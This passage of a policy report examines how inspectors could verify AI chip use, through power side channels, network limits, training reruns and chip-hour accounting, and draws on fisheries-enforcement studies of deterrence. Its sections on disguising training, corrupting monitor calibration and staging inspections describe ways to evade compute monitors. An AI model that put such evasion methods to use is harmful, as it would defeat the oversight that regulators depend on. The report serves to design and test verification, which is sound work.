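An inspector who does not trust the chip's own readings can measure the electricity it draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, ordinary use (inference) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models new to it. Training is recognisable because the chip regularly pauses its heavy calculation to update the model, which makes its power use dip briefly.

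They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, again LoRA mixed with ordinary use, 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. But the researchers added the rule knowing which disguise they wanted to catch, so a new disguise might escape detection more often.

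Another approach is to record the work an operator has declared and flag anything that doesn't resemble it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one chip with a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine results from many chips before acting.

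An operator could also corrupt the recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing during the recordings.

Metering the power supply to a whole building would be easier than attaching a sensor to every chip, which would be slow and intrusive. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a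 false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using a meter that takes only two readings a second.

The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, disguised training also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation for the same result. All the power readings were simulated, and any other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training by power use. Some have since been published, but none from a working data centre.

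Power readings may reveal private information. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have worked out a model's structure from chips' physical signals. A slow meter on the building probably reveals much less than a fast sensor on each cable, which is another reason to prefer the meter.

### Watching or limiting the network

Network taps could let inspectors compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work. This is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the method of analysis as unfinished, and there are no error rates to report. The data could include parts of the model, so both sides would have to examine the tap and be confident that it wouldn't leak them.

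*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the network instead. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections among themselves but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text for users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training, so nobody would have to read the traffic. But a limit that works today may not work for long, because developers are learning to train with less communication. The scattered computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes.

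### Rerunning a sample of the training

Power readings can suggest that a chip is training, but not that it is training the declared model on the declared data. To check that, an inspector can repeat part of the work. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one procedure:

- The developer divides the run into segments and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each.
- It commits to these records by publishing a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.
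- Only then does a random draw decide which segments to check, so the developer cannot prepare those segments specially.
- The inspector loads the starting state, repeats the training with the same data and compares the result with the saved end state.

If 5 per cent of the segments were false, a check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Comparing a rerun with the original is harder, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and an honest rerun never matches exactly. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far honest reruns differ and rejected anything outside that range. Its method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest segments when the set-up stayed the same, and up to 1.1 per cent when the set-up changed. Every form of cheating they tried failed. The checks added 14.3 per cent to the total computation.

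Su and colleagues designed their system for customers who pay another company to adapt a model, and it relies partly on a deposit that a cheating company would lose. Losing a deposit would hardly deter a government with a secret military project. The system also requires disclosing more confidential information than any other method here, since the inspector needs the model and the training data. Rival governments would have to build a data centre that both trusted not to leak them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore lists proofs of training among the methods that need more research.

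### Accounting for undeclared work

Inspectors can confirm everything an operator declared by rerunning it and still miss a second training run that the operator never mentioned. To rule that out, they have to account for all the chips' time. If 10,000 chips were available for 30 days, they had 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verified work took 6.8 million, the operator has to explain the other 400,000.

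The operator could say that the chips were idle, or that the declared work was slow. A power meter limits such excuses, but not by much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could escape notice:

hidden operations ≤ [D × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + U] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation,

where D is the number of declared operations and U is the uncertainty about energy used for everything else, such as fans. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 operations that could each take between 1 and 1.3 units of energy, U is 50 units and a hidden operation takes at least 1 unit. The operator could then hide 350 operations by running the declared work as efficiently as possible and claiming that it was inefficient. The hidden work would also have to fit into the chips' spare time.

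Measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips gave a worst case in which hidden work reached 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work could use less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. The worst case combines assumptions that might not all hold at once, but a schedule designed to keep energy use the same hid at least 41 per cent. When Kimpson and colleagues let inspectors rerun the declared work and added several other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent, which is still equivalent to 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

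### Fish have to be landed, but models can be copied

Fisheries officers who miss a catch at sea can still check it in port, because the crew has to bring the fish ashore to sell it. 1,000 tonnes of tuna cannot leave a port unseen. An inspector can weigh it and a cannery can weigh it again, although people cheat with the certificates. Discarded fish are the exception, because no one can count them after they go back into the sea.

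A trained model is a file. One with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Its owner can copy it to another country while every chip stays at its registered address. The data centre looks the same afterwards, so inspectors who miss the training may find no evidence of it later.

Even a model on public sale may not show how its developer made it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a developer that trains a large model above a legal limit, never releases it, and uses its outputs to teach a smaller model whose own training stays below the limit. Toothfish certificates had a similar weakness, since a genuine certificate could give a false catch area, but the certificate at least arrived with the fish.

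*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests security strong enough to keep a model from leaving its data centre. Inspectors could then watch the data centre as they would a port, because the model would have to stay there. This would require much tighter control of networks and staff than most companies now accept, and one leaked copy would defeat it.

### Should a registry record workloads?

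If a registry collected a description of every large computing job, officials would see a forbidden training run while they could still stop it. But they would also hold a list of each company's projects, which spies would want to steal. Operators would write the descriptions, and the software for checking them still makes too many mistakes to be the sole basis for an accusation. Developers also increasingly improve models by giving them more computation when they answer questions, so labeling a job only as "training" or "inference" could become less useful.

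The alternative is to preserve evidence and examine it only when there is a reason. Fishing cameras already work this way when they store video for later review. For each large job, a registry could hold the customer's name, the number of chip-hours and a hash of the detailed records, while the operator kept the records themselves. Inspectors could request the records after a tip-off or an unusual power reading, or at random, and use the hash to check whether anyone had altered them since. Su and colleagues found that saving the model every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut storage almost 2,000-fold, so keeping the records need not be very expensive.

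The evidence favours preserving records over collecting them all centrally, at least for ordinary commercial work. Preserving them requires little beyond what cloud companies already have, and it doesn't depend on software to judge every job correctly. The main drawback is delay. An inspection six months later could prove a violation and support a penalty, but it could not retrieve a copied model. A treaty meant to prevent a dangerous training run would also need live monitoring at the largest sites, with power meters the operator did not control. In either case, the operator would have to make the records during the run, because nobody could reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

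## Whether monitoring deters violations

A registry would be useful if it helped officials prove violations, and more useful if it discouraged people from diverting chips at all. Economists have a simple rule for when a penalty discourages an offence, and fisheries researchers have gathered evidence on it from a field experiment, comparisons across sea borders and a national crackdown.

### When a violation pays

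Suppose a violation brings a gain G, the chance of a penalty is p and the penalty costs the offender F. Someone who cares only about average profit will break the rule unless

p × F > G.

If an illegal fishing trip earns $100,000 and the chance of a penalty is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter the trip. The penalty includes everything the offender loses, such as the catch, the boat or a licence. The chance of a penalty is usually lower than the chance of being seen because, as Le Billon and colleagues note, officers must also board the vessel, detect the offence and prosecute it successfully. If officers succeeded at each step half the time, a vessel that had been seen would have a one in eight chance of being penalised.

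Rashid Sumaila, who co-wrote the review, estimated with colleagues in 2006 how much fines would have had to rise to remove the profit from offences. Even if authorities detected 20 per cent of offences, the increase would have had to be 24-fold. At detection rates of 5 to 10 per cent, which Le Billon and colleagues consider more realistic, it would have had to be 74- to 173-fold. If the required fine were simply inversely proportional to the detection rate, the range would be 48- to 96-fold, so the estimates must also depend on other assumptions. On either set of figures, courts could hardly have removed the profit with fines alone.

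The same arithmetic applies to chips. A smuggler who made $10,000 on each of 1,000 chips would gain $10 million. If officials caught one smuggler in four, in line with Epoch AI's assumption, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to deter smuggling. If they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed $100 million. A shell company with no assets could not pay either sum, so the penalty would have to fall on the people behind it.

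### Random checks and advance notice

A registry can raise the probability of detecting violations by checking its entries against the hardware. If 1 per cent of the registered chips at a large site are missing, an inspector who checks 300 entries at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is about the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

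The 95 per cent chance of detection applies only if an inspector visits. If officials visit one site in ten each year, the annual chance falls to 9.5 per cent, and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter a violation. With the same total number of checks, officials could visit three times as many sites and make 100 checks at each. Each visit would then have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but the annual chance would double to 19 per cent, although inspectors would have to travel more.

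Advance notice can let an operator hide missing chips no matter how many the inspector checks. Suppose 100 chips are missing from a site with 10,000, and the operator learns two weeks ahead that an inspector is coming. If it brings the 100 chips back for the day, the inspector will find nothing wrong even after checking all 10,000.

An operator who has moved registered chips elsewhere can pass an inspection with borrowed chips if the inspector only counts them, or with copied labels on other chips if the inspector only reads serial numbers. To pass a test of each chip's cryptographic key, the operator would have to retrieve the original chips or copy their keys. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would accept periodic audits, but these are much weaker if the owner knows the date in advance and the auditor only reads labels.

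### Predictable and unpredictable visits in Chile

The best test of unpredictable inspections comes from Chile, which bans the sale of hake each September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to randomise inspections of outdoor markets during the 2015 ban. Fish vendors there move between markets in groups called circuits. The researchers assigned inspections to 83 of 106 circuits and none to the other 23. Inspectors visited some circuits on a fixed weekly timetable and others on days that varied at random. Some circuits had one visit a week and others had two. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

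The researchers measured the result by sending 29 people posing as ordinary shoppers to ask for hake. Inspectors' records would have been a poor measure, because vendors behave differently when inspectors are present. The shoppers did not know which markets were due for inspections. The table shows the change in the share of stalls that would sell them hake, compared with control markets, and the government's cost per fish saved.

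| Measure | Change in stalls selling hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6 percentage points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | −19 points | $4.51 |
| Two visits a week | −7 points | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | −16 points | $4.13 |
| Leaflets, letters and posters for consumers | −13 points | $4.98 |

The difference in effect between predictable and unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036), and the effect of predictable visits was too small to distinguish from zero. The apparent advantage of fewer visits is much less certain (p = 0.28), so this experiment does not show that officials should inspect less often.

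Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak do have a plausible explanation for why extra visits might backfire. Vendors learned to keep hake in a cooler out of sight, or to put it on ice and claim that they had frozen it before the ban. Inspectors were lenient about "frozen" hake, although many vendors admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tricks. If v is the chance of a visit and h is the chance that hiding works, the rule becomes

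v × (1 − h) × F > G,

leaving aside the cost of hiding. More visits raise v, but they also give vendors more chances to learn what inspectors overlook, which raises h. A vendor who expects a visit every second day and escapes 70 per cent of the fines has only a 15 per cent chance of a fine on any given day.

Vendors also seem to have moved their sales to markets and days without inspections, though this evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit. The researchers found no clear sign that illegal hake moved to the control circuits. Fishermen whose villages supplied inspected circuits were 24 percentage points more likely than other fishermen to report earning less than they had the previous September, so the inspections probably affected fishermen as well as vendors.

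The experiment lasted one month, and the shoppers could record whether a stall had hake but not how much it sold. A chip smuggler is also much better equipped than a market vendor. But the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were the same kind of trick as the "frozen" hake, since the brokers allegedly prepared what they expected inspectors to look at. Inspectors of data centres should therefore vary their methods as well as their dates, for example by reading labels on one visit and testing keys on the next.

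### Fishing on either side of a sea border

The 200-nautical-mile limit of an EEZ has no biological meaning, so fishing should be equally good a few kilometres either side of it. A sudden drop in foreign fishing just inside the limit therefore suggests that crews fear being caught. *Property rights and the protection of global marine resources* (Englander, 2019) used AIS data from 2012 to 2016 to make this comparison, and found that fishing by foreign vessels without an access agreement was 81 per cent lower just inside EEZs than just outside.

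Crews that switched off AIS as they crossed the line would produce the same pattern, and crews do switch it off most often near these borders. Englander therefore also counted boats that fish at night with bright lights, which satellites can detect whether or not AIS is on. Total fishing was 75 per cent lower just inside the line in both the AIS data and the light data, so crews switching off AIS probably does not explain the result, at least for fleets that use lights.

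Ten stretches of border accounted for 97 per cent of the effect, and they belong to Argentina, Canada, Iceland, Norway, Peru, the Marshall Islands, the Faroe Islands and the Falkland Islands. Another 56 showed small effects and 112 showed none, although 29 of those had too little foreign fishing nearby to test. The waters with strong effects tended to be the most productive, which suggests that governments enforce their borders where they have most to gain. The comparison cannot separate the effect of tracking from the effects of patrols, fines or diplomacy.

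Comparing the two sides of a border can also exaggerate the effect of enforcement if boats move only a short distance. Suppose 100 boats would fish on each side without enforcement, and enforcement moves 40 from the inside to the outside. An observer then counts 60 boats inside and 140 outside. That is 57 per cent fewer inside than outside, although fishing inside fell by only 40 per cent and the total number of boats did not fall.

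Agarwal and Englander (2025), in *Deterring Industrial Vessels from African Coastal Fisheries*, corrected for this. They studied coastal zones that 20 African countries reserve for small-scale fishers, using the radar detections that Paolo and colleagues published. Only six of the countries deterred industrial vessels: Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Mauritania, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. In the five where the correction worked, the number of industrial vessels inside the zones fell by an average of 46 per cent. Many of those vessels moved farther offshore. In a model of where vessels choose to fish, the fall across each country's whole EEZ was only 8 to 20 per cent.

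The same study shows that tracking data can be a misleading measure of compliance. Across all the zones, AIS showed 67 per cent less fishing just inside the line, while radar showed 28 per cent fewer vessels. The gap may be partly because AIS data measure hours of fishing and radar measures presence, but Agarwal and Englander attribute it to vessels that choose not to broadcast. A chip registry's measure of compliance would be misleading in the same way if it counted only the chips that answer its signals.

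The six successful countries scored higher than the others on surveys of monitoring and inspection, with a median of 92 out of 100 compared with 75. Their penalties were not harsher. Six countries are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern fits a common finding in crime research that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity.

Other satellite studies find that fishing bans can work without eliminating violations. Yuan (2023), in *Fishing Ban*, found that China's seasonal bans cut the number of boats detected at night by about 72 per cent, but that more boats appeared near the Vietnamese border during them. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara's *Satellites show strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*, reserves that ban industrial fishing had on average one-ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometre as unprotected coastal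 waters. Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, detected industrial fishing in 47 per cent of coastal protected areas. Both can be true because a reserve can have few vessels without being empty. Some reserves may also have few vessels because governments put them where few ships fished anyway.

### Indonesia's crackdown on foreign vessels

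Indonesia imposed much harsher penalties than Chile. From late 2014 it sank boats caught fishing illegally, stopped renewing the licences of foreign-owned and foreign-built vessels, and banned transfers of fish at sea. *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral, Mayorga and colleagues, 2018) counted 318 sunken boats and 1,132 vessels that lost the right to fish. In AIS data, foreign vessels' fishing hours fell by more than 90 per cent. The paper estimates that total fishing, foreign and domestic, fell by at least 25 per cent.

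Sinking a boat changes the owner's incentives because it removes the means of repeating the offence. But the sinkings may not explain most of the fall. The sunken boats came mainly from Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia, while the fleets of China, Thailand, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for most of the decline in AIS data. The loss of licences could explain much of that decline even if it deterred no one from illegal fishing. As with the decline in illegal toothfish catch, several measures took effect too close together for researchers to tell how much each contributed.

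The study compares Indonesia before and after the crackdown, without a similar country as a control, and does not track where the barred vessels went. Foreign fishing kept growing elsewhere in the world, so some of those vessels may have moved. Within Indonesia, night-time boat counts rose again in mid-2015 while foreign fishing stayed low, which suggests that domestic boats were replacing foreign ones. Cabral and colleagues projected that if Indonesia did not limit its own fleet, the skipjack tuna catch would fall by 37 per cent by 2035 even with the crackdown, compared with 59 per cent without it.

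Chip controls could displace activity in a similar way. If location checks made smuggling too risky, Chinese laboratories might rent more chips in Malaysia instead. The controls would then look successful if measured only by the fall in diverted chips, even though the laboratories might have as much access to computing power as before.

### What publishing vessel tracks changed

The number of publicly tracked vessels grew from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 110,000 in 2024, according to *Public vessel tracking in global fisheries* (Kroodsma, Bantock and colleagues, 2025). These figures do not measure whether crews obey the rules more often.

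The effect of publication is hard to separate from the effect of enforcement. Indonesia made its VMS data public, and Devex's *Global Fishing Watch set out to achieve transparency but did it* reports that Global Fishing Watch's data helped the government enforce its policy of destroying boats. But the tracks were useful because patrols were ready to act on them, and nobody has shown that publication alone would have had a similar effect.

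Published information can make a problem worse. Peru's fisheries regulator announces short closures of areas where boats have been catching many young anchoveta, a small fish used mainly for fishmeal. In *Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy in Peru's Anchoveta Fishery*, Englander compared these closures with similar areas that the regulator could have closed but did not. The policy increased the catch of young fish by about 50 per cent. Crews learned from the announcements where anchoveta were plentiful, so they fished legally at the edges of the closed areas and returned when those areas reopened. If a registry published which data centres it planned to inspect, smugglers would similarly know which ones to avoid. Publishing the inspection results afterwards would be much less risky.

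### Large companies, resellers and governments

Chile's inspectors dealt with hundreds of small traders, but a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips. Officials could inspect each company every year, so the chance of detection could be far higher than at sea. A fine might hardly matter, however, because a company with 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each has $3 billion of hardware, and a $10 million fine would be about 0.3 per cent of that. The threat of losing future chip deliveries would be a much stronger deterrent, because the company's business depends on them.

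The threat of later punishment would do little to deter a reseller that plans to disappear after one sale. The fisheries evidence is least encouraging on this point, since vessel owners who could change flags and companies escaped penalties for years. Officials would have to act before delivery, by checking who controls the buyer or requiring a deposit, refunded after an inspection.

The formula may not work for governments. No court could impose a meaningful fine on a major power, and its leaders might value a secret data centre more than any trade they could lose. Monitoring could still deter them if they expected other governments to find the site early and respond, for instance by cutting off chip supplies or abandoning their own limits on AI development. The fisheries studies don't test this because they measure how vessels and vendors behave.

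The border study offers better evidence about the governments that do the enforcing, which seem to guard waters that are valuable to them. Malaysia gains investment from hosting data centres, while the United States gains most from keeping chips out of China. A host government may therefore inspect lightly unless it gets something in return, such as easier access to chips.

No published field study appears to have measured whether registering or checking AI chips reduces diversion. CSET's simulation compared the costs of different checks, but it relied on assumptions about how smugglers would behave. The Commerce Department could test the effect of checks by choosing customers at random for unannounced checks over a year, then inspecting both those customers and a control group at the end. As in Chile, the final inspections would have to be separate from enforcement, since officials who look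 harder find more violations.

Testing whether checks deter chip diversion would require many buyers. If 5 per cent of buyers normally diverted chips and the checks halved that share, researchers would need about 900 buyers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could get more cases by randomising shipments rather than buyers, but a buyer who had one shipment checked would probably become more careful with the others, so the comparison would understate the effect.
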